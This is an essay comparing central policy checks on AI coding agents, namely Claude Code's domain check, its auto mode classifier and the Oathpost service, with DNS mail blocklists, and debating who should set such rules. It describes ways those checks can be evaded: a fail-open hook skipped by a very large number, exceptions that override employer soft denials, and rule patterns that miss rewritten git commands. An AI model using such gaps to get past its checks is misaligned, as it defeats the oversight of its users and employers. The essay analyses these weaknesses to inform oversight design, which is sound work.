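# Who should decide what AI agents may do when policy is set centrally

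## How a central service decides what an agent may do

An AI agent is a system that takes actions on someone's behalf, such as running commands, fetching web pages or buying things. Agents make mistakes, and text they read can steer them into doing harm, so developers add a check after the agent chooses an action and before it acts. The check can be a person clicking "approve" or a file of rules on the user's machine. Increasingly, it is a remote service that receives a description of the action and returns a decision based on rules that someone other than the user wrote.

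Since the late 1990s, email servers have checked outside lists to decide whether to accept messages from a given address, and the people who run those lists have been thanked, criticized and sued. Agents now raise the same questions about who should write such rules and how the rule-writer should answer to the people the rules shut out.

### One web page

When a programmer asks Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, to look something up on a blog, the agent calls a tool named WebFetch with the page's address and a question about its contents. Before the page loads, software on the programmer's machine sends the site's domain name to an Anthropic server. In *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools*, the developer Mikhail Shilkov (2025) inspected the program as it ran, then sent the same query by hand for his own blog. He got back one line containing the domain name and a field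 called `can_fetch`, set to true. The server supplies only this decision, and the page itself travels straight from the site to the user's machine, according to a traffic capture in *Inspecting Claude Code's Network Traffic with Linux Namespaces and MITM Proxying*.

In this exchange, Claude Code is the *agent*, and its request to WebFetch is a *tool call*, which is one request by an agent to perform one action through software outside the model. Anthropic's server is the *policy service*, a remote service that answers whether a given action, address or party may pass. The server only answers, and the code inside WebFetch does the blocking, so that code is the *enforcement point*. Anthropic is the *operator* because it runs the service and writes its rules. The *adopter* is whoever configures software to act on the answers. Here that is Anthropic again, since it ships Claude Code with the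 check switched on, and also any employer who leaves the check on. The programmer is the *user*. An *affected party* is anyone who is harmed by a block. If the answer had been no, that would have included Shilkov, who owns the blog. A site owner in that position would lose visits from other people's agents and may never have heard of the service.

In the example, one company holds two of these roles. In email, different organisations usually hold them, and a mail provider that dislikes one list can switch to another. Claude Code's setting for the domain check only turns the check off, so an employer who wants a different list has to supply the rules.

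### The mail lookup

In 1997 two software engineers, Dave Rand and Paul Vixie, started keeping a list of addresses that had sent them spam. They first distributed it as a routing feed, with which a network could drop all traffic from a listed address. Many network managers wanted the list for mail only and weren't prepared to take a routing feed, so Rand and Vixie moved it onto the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory for turning names into numeric addresses. Levine (2010), in *DNS Blacklists and Whitelists*, later wrote down the conventions that had grown up around the idea. A lookup goes like this:

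1. A machine at the address 192.0.2.99 connects to a mail server and wants to deliver a message.
2. The server reverses the four numbers and adds the blocklist's own domain, which gives 99.2.0.192.list.example. (DNS names put the most specific part first and numeric addresses put it last, hence the reversal.)
3. The server asks the DNS for the address of that name, as if it were looking up a website.
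4. If a record comes back, the sender is on the list. By convention the record reads 127.0.0.2.
5. If the DNS reports that no such name exists, the sender is not on the list.
6. The server may also ask for a text record, which gives the reason for the listing and often a link. That text frequently ends up in the error message that the sender receives.

The reply is a code written as an IP address. It always begins with 127, a range that points a computer back at itself, so software that mistakes the code for a real destination does no damage elsewhere. An operator with several categories can combine them by adding their values in the last number. If 2 stands for badly configured relays and 4 for machines infected with malware, 127.0.0.6 means both. Most mail servers ignore the categories and treat any record as a listing.

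Each answer also has an expiry time, and the mail server keeps its copy until then. An answer about a range of dial-up addresses might last several days, because the range hardly changes, while one about machines caught sending spam might last minutes. Keeping copies greatly reduces the operator's traffic, but a correction takes effect only when the old copy expires.

Levine specifies how a server queries a list and how the list answers, but deliberately leaves open what belongs on it. He warns that a manager who consults a list is "entrusting part of his or her server management" to whoever runs it. Some operators who wanted to close a list made it answer "listed" for every address on the internet, so any server still querying it would refuse everybody. In another case, a stranger registered the domain of an abandoned list and pointed every name under it at a web server, which a mail server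 would also read as "everyone is listed". To catch such failures, Levine requires every list to contain an entry for 127.0.0.2 and none for 127.0.0.1. Software that uses the list should test for both from time to time, since a list that includes 127.0.0.1 has broken.

### Lists, scores and classifiers

A *blocklist* is a published or queryable list of addresses, domains or parties to refuse. At any given moment, everyone who checks it gets the same answer, regardless of the message's content.

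A *reputation score* is a number given instead of a yes or no. The DNS scheme can also return scores. Levine mentions lists of approved domains whose replies encode a score and a confidence value, typically on a scale of 0 to 100 or 0 to 255. *Overview of Best Email DNS-Based List (DNSBL) Operational Practices*, by Lewis and Sergeant, mentions services that return an aggregate reputation for an address. An adopter has to pick a threshold to turn the score into a decision.

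Mail filters also build scores of their own out of several lists. Let $x_i$ be 1 if list $i$ contains the sender and 0 if it does not, and let $w_i$ be the weight that the adopter gives to that list. The filter computes

$$S = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

adds whatever other evidence it has, and refuses the message if the total reaches a threshold $t$. Suppose $t$ is 5 and the filter consults three lists with weights 4, 2 and 1. A sender who appears only on the list with weight 4 gets through, and one who also appears on the list with weight 1 does not. The operators wrote the entries, but the adopter wrote the 4 and the 5.

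A *classifier* is a model that judges each action against rules instead of looking it up. Two users can send it the same command and get different answers because they asked their agents for different things. Shilkov could query the domain check to find out his site's status, but a classifier holds no entry for anyone, so a site owner has no status to look up until an agent proposes an action involving the site.

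### What the domain check sees

Claude Code uses a list for domains and a classifier for most other risky actions. According to Anthropic's description of the program's settings, WebFetch asks about a hostname the first time a session needs a page from it. An approval lasts for the rest of the session, but after a refusal or a failed check WebFetch asks again on the next attempt. The query contains the hostname but not the page's path, the programmer's question or the reason for the visit. The service therefore cannot distinguish a security researcher who wants to study a malicious site from an agent that a malicious email has directed there.

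Anthropic says the check uses a blocklist. Shilkov guessed that it covers obviously malicious domains and perhaps also accounts for copyright traps and robots.txt, the file a site uses to ask automated visitors to keep out, but he called the exact rules opaque. The reply he received contained only the domain and the verdict, whereas the mail convention recommends including a line of text with the reason for each listing.

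An adopter can turn the central check off, and WebFetch will then try any address that local rules don't forbid. Docker's software for running agents also includes a fetch tool, and Docker documents the local approach in detail. The adopter lists allowed and blocked domains in a configuration file. An entry for example.com covers the site and its subdomains, and *.example.com covers only the subdomains. Anyone who can open the file can therefore predict whether a fetch will be allowed. But somebody has to keep the file current, while a central operator who learns of a dangerous domain can protect every adopter at once.

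### Auto mode

Claude Code at first relied on users to approve most file edits, commands and network requests. Auto mode gives that review to a classifier. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it as a research preview on 24 March 2026, and it became generally available on 10 July. From 14 August it was the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) justifies the change partly by user fatigue. Users were approving 97% of the prompts they saw, which suggests that many had stopped reading them and so were no longer protected by them. Anthropic concedes that most of those commands were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone can't show how often users approved something dangerous.

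According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor now start in auto mode on every plan and with every cloud provider, in version 2.1.283 or later. In late October Anthropic began extending this default to most of its other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Scripted runs with no mode set start in manual mode instead, as do sessions on older models and sessions in organisations that use the configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law. Administrators can switch auto mode off, and users who have chosen another default can keep it.

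When the agent proposes a tool call, any rule that the user or employer has written for it normally decides whether it runs. If no rule applies, reading files and editing them inside the working directory go ahead without review, except in a few protected locations. The remaining calls, mostly shell commands and network operations, go to the classifier, which is Claude Sonnet 5 by default. If the classifier approves a call, it runs. If the classifier blocks it, the agent learns which rule the call triggered and tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user about each action. In a scripted run with nobody to ask, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent continues with the rest.

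The classifier receives far more than a hostname. When Claude Code sends the request itself, the request includes the user's messages, the agent's tool calls other than read-only lookups, and the project's standing instructions. Anthropic strips out the tools' results so that hostile text in a file or web page cannot manipulate the classifier directly, and a separate scan looks for such text before the agent reads it. As a result, the agent may have relevant information that the classifier lacks. In Anthropic's example, a command's output shows that a code repository is public, but the classifier never receives that output, so the user has to state the fact in a message. In some cases Claude Code supplies the missing information itself. Before a command that would discard unsaved work, it checks whether any such work exists and passes on the result.

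The rules are written in ordinary English. Administrators who want the classifier to trust their company's servers describe those servers as they would to a new engineer. The user's messages also affect what the agent may do. A request to "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, but a request to "force-push this branch" does. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes that the default rules would have allowed. The block lasts until the user lifts it or the software condenses a long conversation and drops the message. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

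### Other builders, other enforcement points

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, offers a counterpart called Auto-review alongside a Full Access mode. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both companies' products against the same attacks in July 2026. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review soon afterwards.

*One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) describes in more detail a much smaller system, Oathpost, a policy service for agents that Shaw also built. The service receives the caller's role and identity, the tool, its arguments, the destination and a few counters of recent calls. It then checks the call against every written rule and returns "allow" or "deny" with a verdict for each rule. For example, a rule might let an analyst's agent search company filings for up to 100 results at a time. If the agent requests more, the service denies the request and states the limit.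 The service doesn't use a model to assess the user's intent, so the same input gives the same answer.

Four enforcement points can call Oathpost: a wrapper in the agent's own code, a gateway in front of a tool server, a proxy on the network path, and a hook that a coding agent runs before each tool call. They receive different information about the same action, so a policy that an operator writes once can cover different things depending on where the adopter installs it. The wrapper receives every argument but no network destination, while the proxy receives the destination and the request's top-level fields but not the tool's definition. Of 1,540 test cases that the service could evaluate, the proxy could not carry 367 and the hook could not carry 1,188, the latter mostly because of how Shaw's test suite was set up. When an enforcement point could carry a case, its answer always matched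 the wrapper's.

### When no answer comes

When a remote service is down, slow or unreachable, the enforcement point still has to allow or refuse the action. It *fails open* if it allows the action and *fails closed* if it refuses.

| What goes wrong | What happens next |
|---|---|
| Claude Code cannot complete the domain check | WebFetch refuses the page |
| Auto mode gets no verdict on an action | Claude Code denies the action |
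| Anthropic's server does not offer reviews for the session | Claude Code sends its own requests to a classifier instead |
| Claude Code cannot download an employer's central settings at startup | By default the session starts anyway, with saved settings or none; the employer can require a refusal |
| A program that computes the employer's policy fails at startup | Claude Code refuses to start |
| The same program fails during a session | The last successful policy stays in force |
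| Oathpost gives no usable decision | By default the call goes ahead and the system raises an alert |

Claude Code fails closed on individual actions, but by default it fails open on an employer's downloaded settings. This is probably because refusing one command delays work by a few minutes, while refusing to start could stop work across a whole company.

Mail servers usually accept any connection that no blocklist flags, so a blocklist that stops responding to lookups, or that its operator has emptied, blocks nothing.

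Failing closed can also block sites that the central service has not prohibited. In tests in the blog post *claude code fix webfetch preflight*, WebFetch refused deepseek.com while the domain check was on and loaded it once the check was off. WebFetch refused the site because the query could not complete, so the refusal doesn't show whether Anthropic had listed it. Claude Almanac's *Settings and Configuration*, an unofficial guide, describes the same failure behind corporate firewalls that block Anthropic's servers, where WebFetch refuses every page with the message "Unable to verify if domain … is safe to fetch".

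When a check fails open, anyone who can make it fail can get past it. Shaw found that Oathpost's hook could not process whole numbers of 2⁵³ (about nine quadrillion) or more, so it never consulted the policy service about a call that contained one. In a session set to fail closed, the hook refused the call but left no record of a decision. In a session set to fail open, it did not stop the call, so an agent could escape the policy by including one such number. The only trace was a counter of missing evidence that went up by one. This seems a good reason to distrust Oathpost's default for actions that are hard to undo, even though an outage at a service that fails closed stops every adopter's agents at once.

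### What carries over from mail

Agent checks resemble the mail lookup in several ways. The decision comes from elsewhere and arrives too quickly for a person to review the case. Shaw measured median decision times between 39.5 and 91.8 milliseconds on a laptop, depending on the enforcement point. Many adopters rely on the same operator, so a bad entry hurts the same party everywhere, just as a good one helps every adopter. Both checks are also easy to miss. A recipient has no reason to notice a message that the mail server turned away, and Shilkov, who didn't have Claude Code's source code, had to watch the program run to find out how its domain check worked.

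Unlike a mail server's lookup of an address, a decision about an agent's action depends on context. The address 192.0.2.99 is the same whoever asks about it, so a mail server can store the answer and reuse it for the next message. The command `git push`, which uploads code, may be routine when the destination is the team's private repository but a leak when the destination is public. A stored answer can't be reused if the next user has a different destination or gave different instructions. The operator's policy also becomes hard to state, because deciding a case requires both the published rules and a conversation that outsiders never see.

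Querying a central service also reveals information to its operator. Mail servers usually query a blocklist about every incoming message, so the blocklist's operator can estimate from its logs how much mail an address sends, and Levine notes that a few have done so. Some operators can also identify who is asking. In the lookups that Abusix documents, for example, the name sent to the DNS includes the customer's key. Heavy users of a list can avoid revealing their queries by keeping a private copy and looking up addresses locally.

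An agent's queries are more personal, because they follow the user's work. The hostnames alone could show that a programmer is reading a competitor's documentation or researching an illness. In the usual setup, Anthropic learns little more from these hostnames, because Claude Code already sends it all prompts and model outputs. Auto mode's server reviews need far more text than a hostname, but that text is sent with the session's model requests, so it goes to a company that is already handling the conversation.

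The domain check is modest, but it is the one that sends data to a new recipient. If a company runs Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Google's cloud or Microsoft Foundry, its model traffic goes to that provider. By default, the hostnames being checked still go to Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *Enterprise network configuration*. Claude Almanac warns that this may breach a company's privacy policy. Administrators can turn the check off with one line of configuration, but they then lose the blocklist.

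## Whether a blocklist gives advice or gives orders

People who run mail blocklists have a standard reply to anyone who complains of being blocked: they have never blocked anybody. They publish a list, and other people's servers refuse the mail. In steps, the argument runs:

1. The operator only publishes an opinion.
2. Each adopter freely chooses whether to act on it.
3. Whoever freely acts on advice is responsible for the act.
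4. So the operator decides nothing for anyone.

Lewis and Sergeant give the most careful statement of the view that a blocklist gives advice. They write that a list blocks nothing unless someone uses it. The list's operator is "expressing an opinion", and a mail administrator who acts on that opinion does so voluntarily and must deal with the consequences. Spamhaus, which runs some of the most widely used lists today, tells administrators that "it's down to you" whether to reject a suspicious message or accept it with a tag for further filtering.

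A company that runs a policy service for agents could offer the same defence, so it matters how much of that defence is valid.

### The first list and its defenders

Vixie and Rand's list became known as the Realtime Blackhole List (RBL). It grew out of a fight with Cyber Promotions, a company that sent its spam through relays to avoid being blocked. Vixie blocked it anyway on his own systems, and many others copied him. He described this to a Harvard law class in 1999, according to a student's notes in the Berkman Center's *Barbed Wire on the Electronic Frontier*. By then the list belonged to the Mail Abuse Prevention System (MAPS), whose three full-time staff and five volunteers were adding about 80 spammers a week and removing about half as many. ClickZ's *MSN Criticized For Open Spam Relays* reported that more than 20,000 organisations subscribed.

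Critics were calling Vixie a vigilante by August 1997. Jon Lewis (1997), in *Paul Vixie is a Vigilante?*, replied that the list made spammers' providers disappear only for the networks that used it, and that he knew of no law requiring every part of the internet to talk to every other. The following year a contributor to the mailing list of the North American Network Operators' Group, or NANOG, compared the RBL to a service through which shipping companies share the names of abusive customers. Each company may refuse whatever parcels it likes, so it may also take advice on which ones to refuse. A vigilante acts without the consent of those affected, he wrote, and Vixie had forced nobody to subscribe. (He was evidently thinking of the subscribers, since nobody had asked the senders.)

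Kletnieks (2001), a systems analyst at Virginia Tech, wrote in *Re: Stealth Blocking*, "MAPS doesn't blackhole your machines. *I* blackhole your machines."

Vixie was less sure. In a 1997 interview, recalled in Slashdot's *Yes Virginia, ISPs Have Silently Blocked Web Sites*, he said that concentrated power had corrupted everyone who ever held it and that he did not feel above human nature. When Jonathan Zittrain of the Berkman Center asked him at Harvard what he would think of the RBL if it were somebody else's project, Vixie conceded that it sounded pretty bad, since one person could cut off a massive part of the net and answer to nobody. But some companies had begun selling accounts that they would not close no matter how much spam came from them, and he thought Congress was too spineless to act. He would have preferred the law to set the policy, and had even expected an early lawsuit against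 him that would leave the decision to a court.

In *black hole lists* (2005), Vixie recalled an old argument with John Gilmore, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation. Gilmore had warned that even a responsibly run RBL would inspire irresponsible imitators, some with political or hateful motives. Vixie admitted this was true, but he still didn't see how the internet could go on without an immune system.

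This defence differs from Kletnieks's because an operator who claims only to give advice denies holding power, while one who pleads necessity admits holding it and argues that somebody had to.

### Lessig and Post

Lawrence Lessig, a law professor then at Harvard, attacked the RBL in a magazine column on the last day of 1998. He predicted a war between "spam vigilantes" and the internet service providers (ISPs) that resisted them (Stanford CIS, *The Spam Wars*, 1998). *What Larry Doesn't Get* (2000), a review of Lessig's book *Code* by another law professor, David Post, contains the fuller exchange. It quotes Lessig as writing, "This is not how policy should be made".

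Lessig argued that a network's design builds in values, such as how far people can speak anonymously or reach strangers, and that choosing among values is political. He thought people should make political choices together, in a setting where they can dissent without punishment, which a private boycott does not provide. He admitted that no such setting existed online and that he did not know what could replace the boycott.

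Post accepted that networks embody values but denied that a collective has to choose them. He argued that English also shapes how people think and live together, and that it develops well through countless individual choices, without a ministry to plan it. If private boycotts don't make network policy, law will have to, and he did not think this was obviously better. A law would need to define spam, and the government enforcing it could jail people and seize their assets. MAPS could only organise a shunning, and it could do so only while people kept subscribing, which Post considered a form of accountability.

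Post's comparison with English is weak, because my choice of words doesn't delete yours before anyone can read them, whereas an ISP's choice of blocklist does roughly that to email from the senders on it. His other argument is much harder to dismiss, because Lessig was comparing a real institution with one that nobody had built. Lessig later proposed a law. Ito (2003), in *Lessig on Spam*, liked the idea of labels backed by punishment but doubted that it would work across borders, and McCullagh (2003), in *A modest proposal to end spam*, reported that Lessig had bet his job on a version with bounties. Congress passed a spam law that year almost unanimously, but it did not settle who should run the blocklists. Individuals and private companies still do most of the work of dealing with spam, according to *Spam Policy and the Myth of the Ungovernable Internet* in Issues in Science and Technology.

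Post's case also depends on there being many lists. He told the Harvard class that a single list would worry him more, and that it would "really bother him" if Microsoft built one into its browser. He didn't expect the market to consolidate, but Vixie did and was trying to bring other lists under MAPS. Both were partly right. Lewis and Sergeant counted more than 700 public lists in 2012, but in *Important updates regarding Spamhaus, an industry blocklist*, Oracle tells email marketers that most global ISPs use Spamhaus more often than any other list, and that most receiving domains will block a sender listed on it.

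### An opinion that software obeys

A blocklist's reply of 127.0.0.2 does not block mail by itself. In 1998, according to a message quoted in *RBL Update* (Linneweh, 1998), one provider accepted mail from addresses on the RBL and added a header so that customers could filter it if they wanted. Other servers refused mail because of the same entries. A listing is still an opinion when someone automates their response to it. If a shopkeeper tells his staff to turn away everyone on a neighbour's list of shoplifters, the shopkeeper is still the one excluding them.

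But the shopkeeper has judged only the neighbour, not the names. A former MAPS employee, in Spam Resource's *ramblings about maps and rbl* (2001), insisted that MAPS could refuse traffic only if a network invited it to, but he granted that adopters often followed the list without reviewing individual listings. For those adopters, the RBL was advice about whom to trust, and each new listing took effect with no human decision after the one at MAPS.

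People on both sides behaved as if MAPS did the blocking. Vixie (1998) wrote "We blackholed microsoft" in *RBL Update* and described a "blockade" of three and a half days, during which Microsoft moved its mail relays to new addresses. Later that year Vixie complained of endless phone calls from people who wanted to get off the list. They were calling MAPS rather than the thousands of administrators whose servers had refused their mail. The former employee feared that charging for the list would reduce its use and therefore its "clout" to make listed organisations reform.

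An opinion meant to influence people is still an opinion. McMahon (2001), writing in the same thread as Kletnieks, called MAPS the email equivalent of *Consumer Reports*, and a product reviewer also hopes that manufacturers will improve. But a reviewer rates a toaster by testing that toaster, and MAPS did not always judge a site by that site's own conduct. Bennett Haselton, who wrote the Slashdot article, ran Peacefire, a site that campaigned against internet filtering. Other customers of his hosting company sold mailing-list software that MAPS thought spammers could too easily abuse. By his account, MAPS listed unrelated sites at the same company, including Peacefire, to put more pressure on it. When a supporter asked MAPS to exempt Peacefire, an officer replied that this was technically possible but against policy, and offered to help find other hosting.

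Haselton is hardly a neutral witness, but he reproduces the officer's reply, which shows that MAPS kept the entry to put pressure on the host, not because it believed that Peacefire sent spam. This suggests a test for the first premise. If the operator would keep an entry even after learning that the address had done nothing wrong, the entry is a sanction rather than an opinion. An entry that the operator would withdraw is an opinion, even if thousands of machines act on it within a second.

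### Who is free to refuse the list

The classic defence best fits Daniel Knight, a mail administrator. In *Hotmail Fights Spam (and So Do I)* (1999), Knight explains why he preferred the RBL to a rival called ORBS. ORBS listed any mail server that strangers could send through, even if no spammer ever had. The RBL, as he understood it, listed a server only after spam had passed through it and its administrator had failed to fix the problem when MAPS made contact. Knight's software let him use only one such list, which limited his choice somewhat, but he knew the criteria, compared the alternatives and could stop whenever he liked. Lewis and Sergeant ask every adopter to do this kind of research and suggest a trial period.

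Adopters like Knight could also disagree with a single entry. ORBS repeatedly listed the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), whose network manager told the Harvard class that some companies simply put MIT on a list of exceptions and went on using ORBS for everyone else. (He thought it helped to be MIT.)

Spam did put pressure on administrators to adopt some defense. Vixie thought in 2005 that if providers paid for staff who could quickly disconnect abusers, the risk of using a blocklist would begin to outweigh the risk of not using one. But the pressure came from spammers, so administrators still chose blocklists freely, just as a person worried about burglars freely hires a guard.

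A contributor to a SEUL mailing list argued in 2005 that once even one organisation subscribes to a blocklist, an ISP can serve its customers better by giving in to the list operator's demands. He therefore doubted that the ISP had a real choice. His argument is sound, but it concerns an ISP that might end up on the list, not one deciding whether to use it. A mail provider that ignores Spamhaus still receives everybody's mail, along with more spam, while a sender that ignores it may lose most of its readers. Wide adoption therefore undermines the conclusion without refuting the second premise, because the operator can cut a sender off from most of the people it writes to even though every adopter chose freely.

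### The customer and the sender

At Harvard, MIT's network manager objected that ISPs subscribe to the list and impose it on their customers. Anyone who wanted broadband in Cambridge had to buy it from MediaOne, so if MediaOne subscribed, its customers couldn't avoid the list without giving up broadband. Post answered that people choose their ISP. Zittrain, speaking for the absent Lessig, objected that this assumes customers know what the ISP is doing. Post replied that voters are poorly informed too, which is a fair comparison with law but doesn't make up for the customers' lack of consent.

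One early defender of the RBL told his customers about it and reported that they loved it, so it is reasonable to say they had agreed to it. But in a 1998 message to NANOG, he called what other adopters told their customers "completely a private matter", and some adopters told their customers nothing.

Hotmail used the RBL to stop its subscribers' outgoing messages to ISPs on the list. One of them said "It's like killing a fly with a shotgun" in a news report that SCN's *Hotmail* reproduces. AboveNet, a backbone network that sold connections mainly to other ISPs, also blocked websites. Between August and December 2000 it stopped two civil-liberties coalitions from sending mail to one of their member organisations, according to the Global Internet Liberty Campaign's *Coalition statement against "stealth blocking"* (2001). The users saw only an error suggesting that the other server was down.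 When Haselton rang AboveNet, pretending to know nothing, and asked whether it blocked sites on the RBL, a technician told him that it wouldn't make any sense. AboveNet stopped the blocking two hours after Slashdot published the story.

The coalition accepted filtered services that advertised themselves as such, and it accepted blocking an actual flood of spam. It objected that people who don't know about a boycott cannot be taking part in it voluntarily. This seems right, and it means that the blocklist can't be defended as voluntary for an ISP customer who has never heard of it. AboveNet's consent covered the use of its own equipment, but nobody had authorised it to consent for the people downstream. The adviser and the adopter were also barely separate in this case, since two AboveNet executives were also owners of MAPS, as Vixie acknowledged on NANOG.

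Senders never consent to a listing, and the usual defense is that they don't have to. One participant on NANOG (2012) argued that nobody has a right to send email to anyone else, because email depends on the receiver agreeing to accept it. This argument is strong when the receiver has refused, but weak in the Hotmail and AboveNet cases, where the people at both ends wanted to communicate and a company in between prevented them. Haselton compared the company to a delivery driver who takes the chocolates someone has sent you for Valentine's Day.

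The property argument also does not answer a complaint that the entry is false. Another participant in the 2012 exchange thought that an operator whose list affects people's business had "better get it right", even if the operator is unpaid. The third premise makes the adopter responsible for acting on the list, but the conclusion follows only if the adopter is the only one responsible. For example, a buyer who relies on a surveyor's report is responsible for buying the house, but the surveyor is still responsible for the report.

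### When "advice" is the right word

The same listing can be advice to one person and, in effect, an order to another. It was advice to Kletnieks, but someone at Virginia Tech waiting for a message that his server refused was bound by a decision two other people had made.

A blocklist's answer is advice only if the person it stops learns that the service objected, knows enough of the reason to weigh it, and can go ahead in that one case without giving up the whole service or being penalized. The operator must also mean the answer as a judgment that new evidence could change.

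Mail administrators found ways to extend some of this to their customers. The provider that tagged messages let readers decide what to do with them. Jain (2003), in *williams spamhaus blacklist*, suggested that a network that blackholes sites should publish the specifics, so that customers who know how can route around the block. Both methods keep the list and most of its benefit, but they require more effort from the reader, and a tag doesn't help someone who never looks at it.

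### An agent that comes with the check switched on

The classic defence of a blocklist is that the operator publishes an opinion, the adopter freely acts on it, and the adopter is responsible. This gives an odd result when a programmer installs Claude Code and never opens its settings, so that the domain check stays on. Anthropic is both the operator and the adopter, because it shipped the check switched on, so the argument makes Anthropic responsible for the block.

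Anthropic could reply, as Post did about ISPs, that the programmer chose Claude Code and could have chosen another agent. But people choose a coding agent mainly for how well it codes, and few can be considering a domain check that an experienced developer discovered only by watching the program run. Keeping a default is very little evidence of consent, because users who have never heard of the setting leave it unchanged, just as those who approve of it do.

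The check also works less like advice than a mail blocklist does. A mail server normally accepts a message when the list doesn't answer, whereas WebFetch refuses the page when its check gets no answer. That refusal can't be based on advice about the site, because no one has given any, so the check is a request for permission.

The default can still be justified. People who never open the settings are probably the most exposed to malicious sites, and a check they had to switch on would miss most of them. Asking them each time might not produce real consent either. Before auto mode, Claude Code users were approving almost every prompt, which looks more like habit than judgment. These are good reasons for a central check, but they depend on the check protecting people. An operator who relies on them has to show that it does, not just that the user agreed.

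A programmer who knows about the domain check, can switch it off and leaves it on is much closer to Knight's position, and the operator can fairly call this consent to the service. But the check still doesn't give advice about a particular site. The reply contains a verdict but no reason, and a programmer who thinks Anthropic is wrong about one domain has to turn off the check for every site, whereas the companies that disagreed with ORBS about MIT only had to add an exception. If an employer controls the setting, the programmer is back in the position of the ISP customer, except that the programmer knows what is happening.

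Auto mode is closer to advice, even though it handles riskier actions. The agent gets a reason with the refusal, and the user can overrule some refusals, such as a blocked force-push, by explicitly asking for that action. The classifier's decision is final only in a scripted run, where there is no user to ask.

An off switch barely helps the owner of a blocked site. If Anthropic's list included Shilkov's blog by mistake, each reader would have to discover the check and turn it off for the entire web before their agent could reach the blog. In practice, Shilkov would have to persuade Anthropic to unblock it.

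## Who claims the right to decide

Anthropic can keep Claude Code away from Shilkov's blog because WebFetch waits for a response from Anthropic's server. Having this power doesn't necessarily give the company the right to decide. The programmer using Claude Code could also claim that right, as could the programmer's employer, Shilkov as the site's owner, the state, or an independent body.

The parties that claim the right to decide do so on different grounds, so several of their claims can be valid at once. But an enforcement point must either allow an action or block it. The companies that make agents have already ranked some of these parties by choosing which rules apply first.

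### The user, the employer and the maker

The user's claim rests on consent. An agent works with the user's files, accounts and money, and a user who may delete their own files by hand may presumably have an agent delete them. The claim fails when the agent's action harms somebody else. For example, a user who tells an agent to publish a colleague's medical records can't consent for the colleague.

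It can also be hard to tell what the user agreed to. An agent may call a tool that calls a second agent, which then contacts an outside service. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare warns in *The Agent Access Model* that information about whom the work is for, and what that person is allowed to do, can be lost along such a chain.

An employer claims the right to decide because it is responsible for its staff. In common-law countries it is generally liable for harm that employees do in the course of their work. It also knows things the maker doesn't, such as which code hosts and services belong to the company. By default, auto mode's classifier trusts only the working directory and the project's own remote repositories, and treats every other destination as a possible leak. Anthropic advises companies to start by naming their code hosts and main internal services, which clears up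 the most common false positives. But a company has most reason to prevent the mistakes it would have to pay for, and those are not always the most harmful. Responsibility for staff is a good reason to restrict them, but it doesn't entitle the company to let their agents harm outsiders.

The maker claims the right to decide on the grounds of expertise and liability. It knows how its model fails, it can learn from attacks on many adopters at once, and people will blame it when something goes wrong. But its expertise is general, so it doesn't know which of a company's servers matter or whether a user meant to wipe a disk. Its liability is also unsettled. A maker that wants to decide because it will be held responsible can't comfortably tell a court that the user was responsible, which is roughly how the AI company Perplexity won an appeal in August 2026.

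### How auto mode ranks them

Suppose an agent wants to run `terraform apply`, a command that can change a company's live cloud systems. In auto mode, Claude Code applies the rules in this order:

1. Permission rules come before the classifier. If a deny rule matches the command, the command doesn't run. If an ask rule matches, Claude Code asks the user. If a narrow allow rule matches, the command normally runs without going to the classifier.
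2. The classifier checks the hard denials. A match blocks the command, and neither an exception nor the user's request can clear it. The built-in hard denial covers data exfiltration, meaning the sending of private data to somewhere it shouldn't go.
3. The classifier checks the soft denials. The built-in ones cover force-pushes, deployments to production and commands that download a script and run it immediately, among others.
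4. If a soft denial matches, an exception can clear it. An exception is a written rule that allows a particular kind of action.
5. If no exception applies, the user can still clear the soft denial with a message that directly and specifically describes the action.

A developer who writes "run terraform apply on the staging servers" therefore gets past a soft denial but not a hard one.

Anthropic writes the built-in rules. Employers can add their own through managed settings, which take precedence over every other source of configuration, according to Anthropic's settings reference. Developers can add entries to the classifier's lists but can't remove the employer's. But an exception overrides a soft denial regardless of who wrote either, so a developer can get past the company's soft denial of `terraform apply` by adding an exception for it. Anthropic warns that the combined lists are "not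 a hard policy boundary". An employer who wants to ban the command has to write a managed deny rule, which blocks it before the classifier runs.

| Rule | What an employer can fix | What a developer can loosen |
|---|---|---|
| Managed deny rule | The employer writes it, and it always applies | Nothing |
| Hard denial | The employer can add entries that developers can't remove | Neither an exception nor a request clears it |
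| Soft denial | The employer can add entries that developers can't remove | An exception or a specific request clears it |
| Narrow allow rule | The employer can forbid developers to write permission rules | Otherwise, a developer can exempt chosen commands from review |

Even under a narrow allow rule, a command that fits the pattern can run without review when it carries a destructive option that the rule's author never thought of. Employers can prevent this by sending every shell command to the classifier. Patterns can also miss commands they were meant to catch. For example, Anthropic's sample ask rule for `git push` doesn't match the same push written as `git -C <dir> push`.

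Adopters can remove the maker's rules, which weakens its position. An adopter who replaces one of the lists without including the defaults loses Anthropic's rules for that list. This can remove even the hard denial of data exfiltration, which no user can override in conversation. An employer can presumably prevent this by putting the built-in rules in its managed settings. Otherwise, Anthropic's rules apply mainly because adopters leave them in place, which most adopters probably do.

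Cloudflare is stricter about letting users clear a denial by asking. "A boundary you can talk your way past is not a boundary," it writes in *The Agent Access Model*. Its reason is that an attacker may be able to supply the text a system uses to infer what the user wants. By that standard, a soft denial fails as a boundary and is closer to a requirement that the user deliberately ask for the dangerous action. That is a sensible way to treat an action the user has every right to take.

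### OpenAI's order of authority

The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave, ranks sources of instructions by authority. In the 2025 editions, OpenAI's own rules came first, then instructions from the developer who built a product on the model, then the user's. Text on a web page had no authority by default, so a notice telling agents to leave did not count as an instruction.

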